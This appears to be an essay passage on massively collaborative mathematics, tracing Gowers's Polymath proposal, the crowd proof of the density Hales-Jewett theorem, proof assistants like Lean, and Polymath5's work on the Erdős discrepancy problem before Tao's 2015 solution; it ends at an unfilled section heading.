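# Massively collaborative mathematics as a test of whether many minds can replace one

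## The question Gowers asked and what would count as an answer

Massively collaborative mathematics is research in which anyone can help work on a mathematical problem, in public and usually online. The name comes from "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?", a blog post of 27 January 2009 by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen give that date in a *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), written by participants in a later project, misdates the post to January 2007. Gowers immediately tested the idea with an experiment, the first Polymath project, which within weeks found a new proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019) counts another fifteen formal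 projects in the following ten years. Later groups moved from blogs to shared repositories of computer-checked proofs, and AI systems now work alongside people in some of these.

The contributions are public, so anyone can trace who supplied which step. This makes the projects unusually good evidence about how far many small efforts can replace one exceptional mind.

### Problems that split and problems that do not

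Gowers took it for granted that crowds could do some kinds of mathematics. One of his examples was the search for ever larger prime numbers, in which thousands of home computers independently test candidates during their idle hours. The other was the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the algebraic structures that describe symmetry). In a follow-up post quoted in Corfield's *Last Person Standing* (2009), Gowers said that one or two people directed that work and parcelled it out to others who worked individually. Both problems can be split into parts that people work on separately and then combine. Splitting up the classification had a drawback, though. The proof runs to some 15,000 pages, and Corfield reports an estimate by the mathematician Alexandre Borovik that in twenty years only one person still working would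 understand it well enough to repair any gap found in it.

Gowers was interested in problems that do not naturally split into subtasks. Mathematicians usually attack these alone or in groups of two or three. He asked whether a large number of people could solve one such problem together, rather than one each.

Most of his reasoning survives, with a running commentary, in Nielsen's response, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Part of Gowers's argument was that solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and someone is more likely to have it if more people are thinking about the problem. How much the extra people help depends on whether they share their ideas. Suppose that a proof needs three separate ideas, and that any one mathematician has a 10 percent chance of having each. Someone working alone finds all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If thirty people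 work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is about 3 percent. If they post every idea as it comes, each idea need only occur to one of them, and the chance rises to (1 − 0.9³⁰)³, about 88 percent. This calculation overstates the group's advantage because it assumes that people's chances are independent, though mathematicians in one field have much the same training, and that the group will recognize a good idea among the many bad ones.

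Gowers also pointed out that a large group knows more than any pair of collaborators, including things that are hard to look up, such as which trick works on which sort of subproblem, or that a proposed lemma is already known to be false. Many conjectures that come up in research are routine to settle but can take days, where the right person could settle them in minutes, and finding that person is often as laborious as doing the work. Nielsen called this the "annoying little conjecture" problem. Putting the question to everyone at once might be an easy way to find the right person. Finally, some mathematicians like to throw out ideas, while others prefer to criticize them, work out the details, or make a coherent picture from a muddle. In a big enough group, each could keep to what he or she does well.

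One worry was that nobody would share good ideas. Gowers thought a public, dated record would reverse the usual incentive, because anyone who held an idea back would fear that someone else would post it first. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion, even if very few people had supplied most of the ideas.

The post ended with twelve ground rules. Comments were to be short, easy to follow and not too technical, at least at the start. Half-formed and probably wrong suggestions were welcome. Anyone who thought they could answer a question by working privately for a couple of weeks was instead to explain briefly why it looked answerable and see whether the group got there sooner. Technical work was useful mainly if it produced a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof. The ideal was a solution that required no individual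 to think all that hard, because the hard thinking would take place in a "super-mathematician" made up of bits of many people's brains.

Gowers's proposal depends mainly on a hope he stated in parentheses, that every big idea breaks down into a sequence of small ones. If it does, a problem that looks indivisible can be divided into individual thoughts, and the division can emerge from the conversation without anyone planning it. Nielsen saw the same thing in open-source software, where volunteers settle who does what as the need arises. He cited the view of Mike Beltzner, a manager on the Firefox browser, that projects almost invariably failed when people went away and came back with big polished pieces. But software is an easier case, because a programmer generally knows what a program is supposed to do before anyone writes it, whereas in an open problem nobody may know what the next lemma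 should be. Gowers had in mind problems of middling importance. He doubted that people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or that anyone would bother with a very minor question.

### Collective superintelligence and three tests

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom makes a much broader claim about many minds. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" which, taken as a whole and across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips" any cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, including groups such as firms and scientific communities. No mathematical project could meet this definition, since mathematics is a single domain. But such a project can test the idea the definition depends on, that joining lesser minds yields something none of them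 had.

Bostrom is guarded about this. He writes that groups excel at problems whose parts people can pursue in parallel and verify independently. He expects them to do badly where the parts depend on one another in complex ways and no step can be checked on its own, or where the solution needs a new way of representing the problem. For such problems, he says, "quantity is a poor substitute for quality". His example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote and an office building full of hacks might never have equalled. Gowers drew a similar distinction in 2009, but he hoped a crowd could solve the second kind of problem too.

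Bostrom illustrates a loosely organized collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet like ours with a million times the population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and its science advances very quickly. A sceptic about crowds can accept all of this, because a large population might do well merely because it contains more exceptional people, rather than because its members combine their efforts. Three questions help to separate these explanations in actual projects: whether the group solved what strong individuals had not, whether it would have succeeded without its top contributors, and whether more contributors brought more progress.

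Before we can say that a group solved a problem strong individuals could not, we need to know who had tried it and how hard. Gowers supplied a modest baseline for his own experiment by choosing a problem on which he had tried an idea and soon got stuck. Solving a problem that no strong mathematician had attempted would prove little. So would reaching a result that an expert was about to reach anyway, and this is hard to rule out. The groups were also never random samples of mathematicians. Rehmeyer (2010), in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, describes Gowers's blog as one of the most read in the subject, so an invitation there was likely to reach very strong people.

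Nobody can rerun the project without its top contributors to see whether the group needed them. The best available evidence is the public record, which shows where the decisive steps came from. Counting comments is a poor guide to this. Nielsen cites a study of open-source software in which the number of contributions that change *l* lines of code falls off roughly as *l* to the power −1.13. One-line changes are therefore the most common, but under that law each tenfold range of sizes accounts for about seven times as many lines as the range below it, so the large contributions make up most of the program. Nielsen guessed that the small ones still matter a good deal for momentum and morale.

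There is some experimental evidence that a group's performance depends on more than the ability of its best member. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarizes a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who gave groups tasks such as visual puzzles, negotiation and checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and this had more to do with the members' ability to coordinate than with their average or highest intelligence. It is unclear how far this applies to mathematical research, because anybody can make a move in checkers, but most people, including most mathematicians, cannot contribute anything useful to a given research problem.

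The remaining question is whether adding more people brought more progress. A group of thirty may beat a group of three and still gain nothing from growing to three hundred. Gowers came to think that his first project had not been massive. *On scaling up the Polymath project*, by Nielsen, quotes his reason, which was that one had to understand the big picture to make even a small contribution. Nielsen added that the effort of following a conversation grows with the number of people in it, until they spend all their time keeping up and none on the problem. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to understand each other, and fifty people form 1,225. Nielsen guessed that the first project had come near the limit, and had passed it for some who would have liked to join.

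Evidence from science as a whole is hard to interpret on this point. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the decline on a large community's inability to notice and spread its own discoveries. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. Only the first explanation would count against adding minds, and informal tallies like this one fit both. A single project is easier to interpret because the problem stays the same while the group grows.

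### Proof assistants, formalization and blueprints

Much of the effort in a large collaboration goes into judging other people's work. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice in mathematics, where a group of usually fewer than ten people, often acquainted, discuss a problem, write up pieces of a solution and check one another's work until they are confident enough to submit a paper to referees. This fails with more than fifty contributors of varied backgrounds, because they trust one another less and produce more than anyone can read. The Polymath projects relied on human moderators to review and integrate contributions.

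A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, takes over part of that job. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two examples. Writing a definition, theorem or proof in such a language is called formalization. To formalize the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, one first defines "even", for instance by saying that a whole number is even when it equals *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*. The proof must then get from *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s* to *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). A human reader accepts this at a glance, but the proof assistant needs a justification for each rearrangement. Its built-in commands, called tactics, can find routine justifications automatically.

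In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check. Users write in a richer, more convenient language, and other software translates their work into the bare logical steps that the kernel accepts or rejects. A faulty deduction should fail at the kernel, so it matters little whether a proof came from a professor, an amateur or a language model, or whether the tactics used to build it contain mistakes. Errors in the kernel are rare but do occur, and Bolan and colleagues used separate checking programs as a further safeguard.

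Mathematicians did not take up these tools for the sake of crowds. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), in a review of Hartnett's history of Lean, mentions Tom Hales, who wanted to convince the world of a proof, and Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself. For collaboration, what matters is that a checked lemma is safe for a stranger to use. Gowers had asked in 2009 for modules that others could use without understanding the proof, but then they had to trust whoever wrote the module, or a colleague who had read it. Now they can rely on the kernel. Formalized results can also go into a common library, which for Lean is called Mathlib, and later projects start from there. (The libraries need upkeep, as the same review recalls: a theorem formalized in one early version of Lean might break in the next.)

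Many projects also use a blueprint to show newcomers what to do. A blueprint is a readable plan of the proof, cut into small linked lemmas. A tool by Patrick Massot and others connects each item in the plan to its formal version and draws a coloured graph showing the dependencies and the remaining work. Tao (2023) called the effect of combining Lean with a blueprint "decoupling". Contributors can prove one lemma without fully understanding the whole argument, people who do understand it can work on the blueprint without knowing the mechanics of Lean, and Lean experts can choose good definitions without being specialists in the field. Participants can also formalize a theorem before the lemmas it depends on. For formalization, this removes the obstacle Gowers had run into, that every contributor needed to understand the whole argument.

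People still have to check that the statements mean what they should and to plan the proof. If somebody had carelessly defined "even" to cover any number of the form *r* + *s*, every whole number would be even, and the kernel would certify a correct but worthless theorem. As Bolan and colleagues stress, only human review guards against such mistakes, and an AI tool that edits definitions as well as proofs makes them more likely. As for the plan, a typical blueprint starts from a proof that somebody has already found, so Bolan and colleagues could not draw one up in advance when they took on questions with no known proofs. A blueprint divides the work that remains after a proof is found, whereas Gowers hoped to share the work of finding it.

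## The first Polymath project: a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem for his first experiment. The theorem concerns noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew it was true, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

We can label each cell of a 3 × 3 tic-tac-toe board by its row and column, so that 11 is the top left cell and 23 is the right-hand cell of the middle row. The theorem concerns how many cells one can fill without completing a "combinatorial line". We make such a line by taking a template with at least one wildcard, x, and replacing every x by 1, then by 2, then by 3. The template 2x gives the middle row (21, 22, 23), and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The board's seven combinatorial lines are the three rows, the three columns and that diagonal.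 The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) wins at tic-tac-toe but is not a combinatorial line, because its first coordinate rises while its second falls.

A set of six of the nine cells can contain no combinatorial line. If we remove 11, 23 and 32, every row and every column loses a cell, and so does the diagonal through 11. Any set of seven cells contains a line, because removing only two cells leaves at least one of the three rows complete.

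A three-dimensional board has 27 cells, which we can label from 111 to 333. An *n*-dimensional board has 3ⁿ cells, one for each string of *n* digits chosen from 1, 2 and 3. For boards of side three, the theorem states that for every fraction δ greater than zero, any set of at least δ3ⁿ cells contains a combinatorial line once *n* is large enough. For example, any set with at least 1% of the cells contains a line if the board has enough dimensions. The full theorem extends this to boards of any side *k*.

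The full theorem matters well beyond games because it implies Szemerédi's theorem, a central result of combinatorics. According to that theorem, any set containing a fixed fraction of the numbers from 1 to *N* includes evenly spaced sequences of any chosen length, if *N* is large enough. If the digits are relabelled 0, 1 and 2 and each string is read as a number in base three, a line becomes an evenly spaced sequence. The line 102, 112, 122, for example, becomes 11, 14, 17. Few evenly spaced sequences come from lines, so finding a line is harder than finding a sequence.

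### What Gowers wanted

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the side-three case first and the full theorem in 1991, according to *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012). They used ergodic theory, which studies how a system behaves when the same transformation is applied to it repeatedly. Their proof does not show how many dimensions are enough. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), which the project wrote under the collective pseudonym Polymath, states that ergodic methods could not supply such a number even in principle, because they rely on the axiom of choice. Specialists had been replacing ergodic proofs with finite, combinatorial ones, and regarded this theorem as a key goal.

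Gowers asked for less than that. He proposed one line of attack on the side-three case, and would have counted the project a success if it either made the approach work or explained why it could not. He wanted to adapt the triangle removal lemma: if a network has few triangles for its size, deleting relatively few links can remove them all. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, quotes his estimate that the chances of success were "substantially less than 100%". But Rehmeyer reports that Gowers was fairly sure a combinatorial proof existed, since people had found such proofs for closely related theorems.

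So the project had a better starting point than most research, because the theorem was already known to be true. But a combinatorial proof had been missing for eighteen years, and Gowers had failed to find one with his own method. The problem was a respectable one for the first test above, whether a group can solve what strong individuals have not, though there is no record of how many others had tried to solve it.

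### From 1 February to 10 March 2009

Discussion opened on Gowers's blog on 1 February. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reports that the first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia; Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona; and Terence Tao of UCLA, who, like Gowers, is a Fields medallist. By the end of the first week, participants had posted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments, and Nielsen (2009), in *Update on the polymath project*, counted about 14 people who had made real mathematical contributions.

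The group soon widened its aim to finding any combinatorial proof of the side-three case. In separate discussions, participants considered triangle removal, other possible strategies and the obstacles to each. The Polymath1 wiki preserves some of the failures, including an outline of a different kind of proof, a density-increment argument, marked "ultimately didn't work". A second density-increment outline worked. On 24 February Gowers wrote "Got it!" in a comment and promised the details in an hour, after giving a lecture. On 10 March, 37 days after the start, he declared the problem probably solved.

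The participants had abandoned the route he proposed and proved more than he asked. The argument for side three extended with little trouble to every side *k*. Nobody expected this, because going from sequences of length three to longer ones had been a serious difficulty in the four main earlier approaches to Szemerédi's theorem. Polymath could not fully explain why it was easy this time. The result also gave arguably the simplest known proof of Szemerédi's theorem.

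Meanwhile, Tim Austin, a mathematician at UCLA, was inspired by a few of the blog comments and found another new proof of the theorem, using ergodic methods. He had released it by 20 March and, Nielsen reports, cited the project as crucial to his work. Austin's proof is good evidence for Gowers's claim that half-formed ideas are worth publishing. It also complicates the comparison between crowds and individuals, because the crowd supplied hints and one person turned them into a proof.

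Writing up the proof took longer than finding it. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* says this was because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. The group posted its paper in October, and Tao credited Ryan O'Donnell, a theoretical computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, with most of the writing. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, published the paper in 2012.

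### How the proof works

A density-increment argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a set *A* fills a fraction δ of a very large board and contains no line. The next step is to prove that *A* fills at least δ + *c* of some smaller board inside the first, where the gain *c* depends only on δ. The smaller board still has many dimensions, and *A* still has no line in it, so we can repeat the argument there. Because the gain gets no smaller as the density rises, *A* would eventually have to fill more than 100 percent of some board. This is impossible, so *A* must contain a line.

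These smaller boards come from templates with several wildcards. In the template x2yx, for example, x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3 independently, which gives nine strings. These form a copy of the 3 × 3 board inside the four-dimensional one, and any line in the copy is also a line in the large board. The remaining task is to find a copy on which *A* is unusually dense, which takes three steps.

**The proof rules out some strings.** Each set of positions defines a family of strings, those with 3s in exactly those positions and 1s and 2s everywhere else. Every string on the board belongs to one of these families, so *A* has density of about δ or more in at least one of them. With five digits, for example, the family might be the strings whose only 3 is at the end. If *A* contains 11213 and 12223, which are two points of the line with template 1x2x3, it cannot contain the third point, 13233.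 By a strengthened form of the theorem for boards of side two, *A* contains many such pairs, so it must avoid many strings.

The avoided strings form a set with a simple structure. For example, 13233 is avoided exactly when *A* contains both 11213 and 12223, the strings made by changing its two extra 3s into 1s and into 2s. Within this family, whether 11213 is in *A* depends only on where 13233 has its 2s, and whether 12223 is in *A* depends only on where 13233 has its 1s. The avoided set is therefore the overlap of two sets, one determined by the positions of the 2s and the other by the positions of the 1s.

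Since *A* avoids part of the region, it must be denser in the rest. For example, if *A* fills 30 percent of a region but none of a certain tenth of it, it fills a third of the other nine tenths. In this proof, the rest of the region divides into three pieces with the same simple structure as the avoided set, and *A* is denser than before on at least one of them.

We now cut that piece into boards. We start with a set in which membership depends only on the positions of the 1s. The theorem for side two, in a version for several wildcards, gives a small board in this set that uses only the digits 1 and 2. Changing 2s into 3s never takes us out of the set, so the wildcards can take the value 3 as well, and we get a full board of side three. We remove this board and repeat until almost nothing is left, then handle the condition on the 2s in the same way. Since *A* has extra density on the piece,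 and boards make up nearly all of the piece, *A* must have extra density on at least one board.

This sketch leaves out two difficulties. First, a random string of 300 digits nearly always has about 100 of each digit. If we fix 3s in 100 places and choose the other digits at random, we typically get about 167 3s, and *A* may contain no strings that unbalanced. The participants solved this by weighting the strings so that every possible combination of digit counts was equally likely. Second, once we remove some boards, we may no longer be able to swap 2s and 3s in what remains. The participants showed that one can divide the remainder into parts where the swap still works on a smaller number of digits. This part of the proof was partly inspired by ergodic methods.

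The overall plan came from an older argument by Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi about triangular patterns of points in a flat grid. Polymath describes a "dictionary" that translates each notion in that argument into one about strings. At first the translation looked hopeless, because Ajtai and Szemerédi had relied on Szemerédi's theorem, and the natural substitute, the theorem for side two, is much weaker. A key discovery was that the side-two theorem is strong enough in its version for several wildcards. Gowers had hoped that big ideas would break down into small ones, and this proof fits that hope fairly well, since it consists of a known plan, a change of weighting, a weaker tool that suffices, and a repair. But people still needed a good knowledge of the field to recognize which plan was worth translating.

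The new proof also gave the first estimates of how many dimensions are enough, and they are enormous. For side three, the bound is a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is proportional to 1/δ². A tower of height four is 65,536, and one of height five has nearly 20,000 digits. Each increase in the side of the board moves the bound up to a faster-growing kind of function in a sequence called the Ackermann hierarchy. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the group's strategy but simplifies it significantly, and *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) replaces the Ackermann-type bound with a primitive recursive one, which grows much more slowly.

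### Counting cells on Tao's blog

While Gowers led the search for a proof, Tao led a parallel effort to find the largest number of cells that can be chosen on small boards without containing a complete line. In dimensions one to six the answers are 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450. As a share of the board, this is two thirds in the first three dimensions, 64 percent in the fourth and just under 62 percent in the fifth and sixth. The theorem implies that the share approaches zero as the dimension grows, but the decline starts very slowly.

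Some of these values are easy to get from the previous one. A board consists of three copies of the board one dimension down, so its value is at most three times as large. Since the value in five dimensions is 150, the value in six is at most 450, and one only has to find 450 cells that work. But in four dimensions the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 54, and someone has to prove that 53 is impossible.

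This was a more divisible problem than finding a general proof. One person could look for larger sets without lines while another tried to lower the upper limit, and either could report a result that others could use. The participants kept a spreadsheet of the best limits in each direction and ran a genetic algorithm, a program that searches by repeatedly varying its most successful candidates. A group of authors that only partly overlapped with the first published the results as Polymath (2010), in *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers*. (Moser numbers answer the similar question in which every straight line counts, including the other diagonal.)

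Dividing the project between the two blogs worked, but *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that dividing the work further within either half mostly did not. The exception was a reading group that Tao set up to study background material.

### How many people took part

Published figures for the number of participants range from about six to more than a hundred because they measure different things. By July 2009, 118 people had posted in the project's discussions, but many comments were about procedure, so this figure measures interest more than work on the proof. Press coverage of a later study of the project gave about 39 contributors, which is consistent with Pease and colleagues' statement that fewer than fifty people participated actively. Rehmeyer counts 27 people who commented during the six weeks in which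 the group found the proof.

Nielsen got the figure of 23 by counting everyone credited in the project's timeline with a notable mathematical contribution as of 20 March, though he warned that the timeline was a very imperfect guide. Gowers wrote that he had expected dozens of contributors, but "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Rehmeyer puts this handful at about six people, who remained once the group had found a productive approach.

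These figures are compatible, since perhaps two dozen people supplied some useful mathematics, mostly in the early weeks, and about six carried the argument to the end. Both numbers are large for a mathematical collaboration, but neither is massive. The core members also worked much harder than Gowers's picture of a "super-mathematician" had suggested. O'Donnell told Rehmeyer that he spent four or five hours a day thinking about the problem, just to have a minor suggestion or a question to post. Boris Bukh, then at Cambridge, made important early contributions but stopped after a few days, because the project was taking up his time and he felt he was duplicating others' work. Gowers came to doubt the idea of a super-brain, although he still thought the method very fast. He said that in a large group somebody often sees quickly why an idea will fail, which saves the others from working the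 idea out in detail.

### Which comments mattered

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, tried to measure who had contributed what. They mapped which of 1,228 comments referred to which, and estimated each participant's seniority from Google Scholar citation counts. As Pease and colleagues describe the method, a comment counted as important if it was a milestone on the project's timeline or helped lead to one, if it set off many other comments, or if it usefully connected other contributions. Cranshaw and Kittur also calculated how central each comment was in the network.

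Gowers and Tao wrote the most comments, and theirs were among the most highly rated. They also acted as leaders by summarizing progress, judging which parts of a discussion were relevant and suggesting where to go next. The analysis pointed to a third possible leader. But some people who commented only a few times made very important comments, and seniority predicted neither how much people wrote nor how important their comments were. Most of the core contributors had joined very early. Cranshaw and Kittur suggested that the growing mass of technical material made it hard to join later.

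The finding about occasional contributors is the best evidence from this project that opening the discussion was worthwhile. A conventional collaboration between Gowers and Tao might have missed those comments. Still, the study cannot show that the proof depended on them, or that either man could have left without stopping the project. One weakness of the ratings is that Tao, one of the main participants, led the effort to compile the timeline, beginning in March, and so helped decide what would count as a milestone. The number of replies to a comment measures attention, which a Fields medallist gets more easily than a stranger. Pease and colleagues also wanted more justification for the way the study measured leadership.

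### What the blog did to the work

The volume of material made the discussion hard to keep up with. It eventually ran to at least 800 comments and about 170,000 words, or roughly 200 words per comment, longer than the brief remarks Gowers had in mind. *Strength in numbers* (2014) quotes him as saying that just keeping up required a substantial commitment that few people could make.

Barany (2010), in *\[B\]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, examined how the participants coped with the blog format. A blog lists comments in order of time, whereas an argument branches and returns to earlier points. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer back to them. When he and Tao split the discussion into several threads, they gave each its own block of a hundred numbers. Late in February, after a poll, Gowers let people reply directly beneath an earlier comment,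 which made it easier to see which remarks had drawn a response. The participants also kept a wiki for background material and wrote frequent summaries. WordPress, the blogging software, could display mathematical notation but often mangled it, and once turned the number 48, in brackets, into a smiling face. Only the owner of the blog could correct a comment.

These arrangements affected the mathematics. Barany argues that the format favoured ideas people could explain adequately in a comment, and that other approaches risked faltering because contributors could not convey or grasp them well enough. Gowers and Tao also did most to separate promising suggestions from the rest, simply by responding to them. The project thus relied partly on their judgement for sorting that a larger crowd would have had to do some other way. But Nielsen, who had initially expected the single stream of comments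 to be too restrictive, found that it kept the conversation and the group from breaking up.

As a remedy, Gowers proposed what he called a proof-discovery tree, a set of linked web pages on which each question would branch into smaller ones until someone had answered them all. Newcomers could then work on one branch without following the whole discussion. He told Rehmeyer that his model was open-source software projects. On his blog, he imagined a proof that nobody needed to understand as a whole, with a purely formal check to determine when it was complete.

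## The Erdős discrepancy problem and the Polymath projects that stalled

The participants in the first project knew that their theorem was true, and they proved it by translating an older plan. Those in Polymath5, which began within a year, had neither advantage. They worked on a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made around 1932, and gave up in 2012 without a proof. In 2015 Terence Tao, one of the participants, proved it in a paper under his own name. We can therefore see what an individual took from a group's work on the same problem.

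### Plus ones and minus ones

Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has infinite discrepancy. To measure discrepancy, we choose a spacing, say 3, and add up the terms in positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping anywhere. The discrepancy is the largest absolute value that any such sum reaches, over all spacings and stopping points. In the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, for example, the sums at spacing 1 never exceed 1, but at spacing 2 every term is −1, so the sums fall without limit. Each sum must start at the position equal to the spacing. In 1964, Klaus Roth settled an easier version in which the sum may start anywhere.

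Twelve terms are too many to keep every sum between −1 and 1. A sum of an even number of terms is even, so it would have to be 0. At each spacing, the terms must then cancel in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. We can assume term 1 is +1, since otherwise we could reverse every sign. Then term 2 is −1. At spacing 2, term 4 must cancel term 2, so it is +1, and at spacing 1, term 3 must cancel term 4, so it is −1. At spacing 3, term 6 must cancel term 3, so it is +1, which makes term 5 −1 at spacing 1. At spacing 5, term 10 must cancel term 5, so it is +1, which makes term 9 −1 at spacing 1. Term 12 would then have to be +1 to cancel term 9 at spacing 3 and −1 to cancel term 6 at spacing 6, which is impossible.

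Eleven terms can work, as in + − − + − + + − − + +. The question is whether the same happens when the limit is 2, 3, or a million.

### What Polymath5 found and where it stopped

Kalai (2021) recalls in *Polymath projects 2021* that Gowers offered his readers nine possible topics, and they chose the Erdős discrepancy problem in polls. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) counted 2,586 posts on the project by 107 people between 17 December 2009 and 2 September 2012. The first Polymath project drew slightly more people but only 1,867 posts. In both projects, the most active tenth of participants wrote about 80 percent of the posts.

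The participants began with experiments. One of their programs found sequences of 1,124 terms whose sums all stay between −2 and 2, which was a surprise because a limit of 1 allows only eleven terms. The result also showed why the problem was hard. Gowers (2015), in *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions*, a survey written before the solution, points out that any proof has to show that the sums eventually pass every limit without also implying the false claim that they pass 2 within a thousand terms.

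The group wrote on its wiki that a computer was unlikely to settle even the limit of 2 by a clever search. Konev and Lisitsa, two computer scientists at Liverpool, did so in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014). They translated the question into a long list of logical conditions and gave it to existing SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying all the conditions at once. On an ordinary PC, one solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms in about 13 minutes. Another took six hours to produce a proof that 1,161 terms are impossible. The proof filled 13 gigabytes, about the size of Wikipedia at the time, and did not show how to handle higher limits. With a limit of 3, sequences can run to at least 130,000 terms.

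Another difficulty was that some sequences come very close to being counterexamples. The repeating pattern 1, −1, 0 has discrepancy 1, and it is not a counterexample only because Erdős did not allow zeros. We can replace the zeros by dividing each position by 3 until it is no longer divisible by 3, then writing +1 if the result leaves remainder 1 and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. The sum of the first *n* terms is then the number of 1s in *n* written in base three. For *n* = 13, which is 111 in base three, the sum is 3. The sums are unbounded, as Erdős predicted, but none exceeds 13 in the first million terms, while a random sequence would typically reach a sum of around 1,000.

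This sequence is completely multiplicative, meaning that the term in position *mn* is the product of the terms in positions *m* and *n*. In such a sequence, the terms at spacing 3 are the original sequence multiplied by its third term. Every spacing therefore gives the same sums, up to a change of sign, so one only has to study spacing 1. Erdős had already singled out this case. The participants saw partly multiplicative patterns in their long computer-made sequences, but the patterns broke down towards the end, as if this structure could keep the sums small only up to a point.

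Tao then found a precise link between multiplicative sequences and all the others. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so we can record 12, which is 2² × 3, by its exponents (2, 1). Multiplying numbers adds their exponents. A sequence becomes a pattern on a grid of exponents, and we can use Fourier analysis to write any such pattern as a mixture of pure waves. Each pure wave is a completely multiplicative sequence whose terms can be any complex numbers of size 1, not only +1 and −1. The squares of the waves' weights add to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. If all the sums of the original sequence were bounded, the sums of a multiplicative sequence drawn at random with these probabilities would be bounded on average. Showing that this cannot happen would therefore prove Erdős right.

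The group got no further on this route because nobody knew how to control multiplicative sequences well enough. Gowers wrote that, on a pessimistic view, the reduction showed only that the multiplicative problem was probably just as hard as the original.

Moses Charikar, another participant, suggested a different approach, which was to find two sets of non-negative weights, one for the evenly spaced sums and one for the individual terms. The first set had to add up to 1 and the second to infinity, and for any sequence of real numbers, the weighted total of the squared sums had to be at least the weighted total of the squared terms. In a sequence of +1s and −1s, every squared term is 1, so the second total would be infinite and the sums would be unbounded. The participants searched for such weights by computer and tried to guess a formula from the output. But cutting the problem off at a finite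 length distorted the results, and because very long sequences with small sums exist, only enormous calculations could be very informative. Tao's later proof implies that suitable weights exist but does not provide any.

### September 2015

In January 2015 Kaisa Matomäki of the University of Turku and Maksym Radziwiłł of Rutgers University found a way to study how neighbouring terms of a multiplicative sequence are related. Number theorists had thought this was out of reach. Tao began working with them on applications, and on 6 September he described some of this work on his blog, comparing the problem to a Sudoku puzzle.

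Three days later a reader, Uwe Stroinski, commented that the argument reminded him of Polymath5, where some participants had tried to prove a small multiplicative case by hand. He asked whether the new results could help. Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University who had taken part in Polymath5, quotes the exchange in a comment under *Frogs and Lily Pads and Discrepancy* (2015). Tao replied that the two were similar on the surface, but he doubted there was a real connection. A second reader, "kodlu", seconded the question. Tao looked again and saw a possible link to a conjecture by Peter Elliott about multiplicative sequences. On 11 September he posted a proof that a version of Elliott's conjecture would imply Erdős's. He submitted the full solution on 17 September, eight days after Stroinski's comment.

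In *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, Tao (2015) starts from the Fourier reduction and supposes that some random multiplicative sequence has bounded sums, counting from the first term. If the bound is 4 in absolute value, any 100 consecutive terms add up to at most 8 in absolute value, because their total is the difference between two such sums. The square of that total is then at most 64. If neighbouring terms were unrelated, the squares would average about 100, so neighbouring terms must be related.

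Elliott's conjecture describes the multiplicative sequences for which this is possible. Roughly, they have to imitate a Dirichlet character, which is a repeating multiplicative pattern such as 1, −1, 0. In a companion paper, *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2015), Tao proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which later terms count for less in the average. This was enough to solve the discrepancy problem. He combined the methods of Matomäki and Radziwiłł with a new argument about entropy, a measure of how random a sequence is. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Magical Answer to an 80-Year-Old Puzzle* (2015), he examined the sequence chunk by chunk and showed that each chunk either gives the result he wants or lowers the entropy by a definite amount. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so some chunk must eventually give the result.

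The remaining sequences imitate a Dirichlet character. Tao showed that their sums grow without limit, much as the sums in the base-three example do. He extended an argument that Polymath5 had already worked out, and the number theorist Andrew Granville noticed a cancellation that simplified it.

### Whose proof was it?

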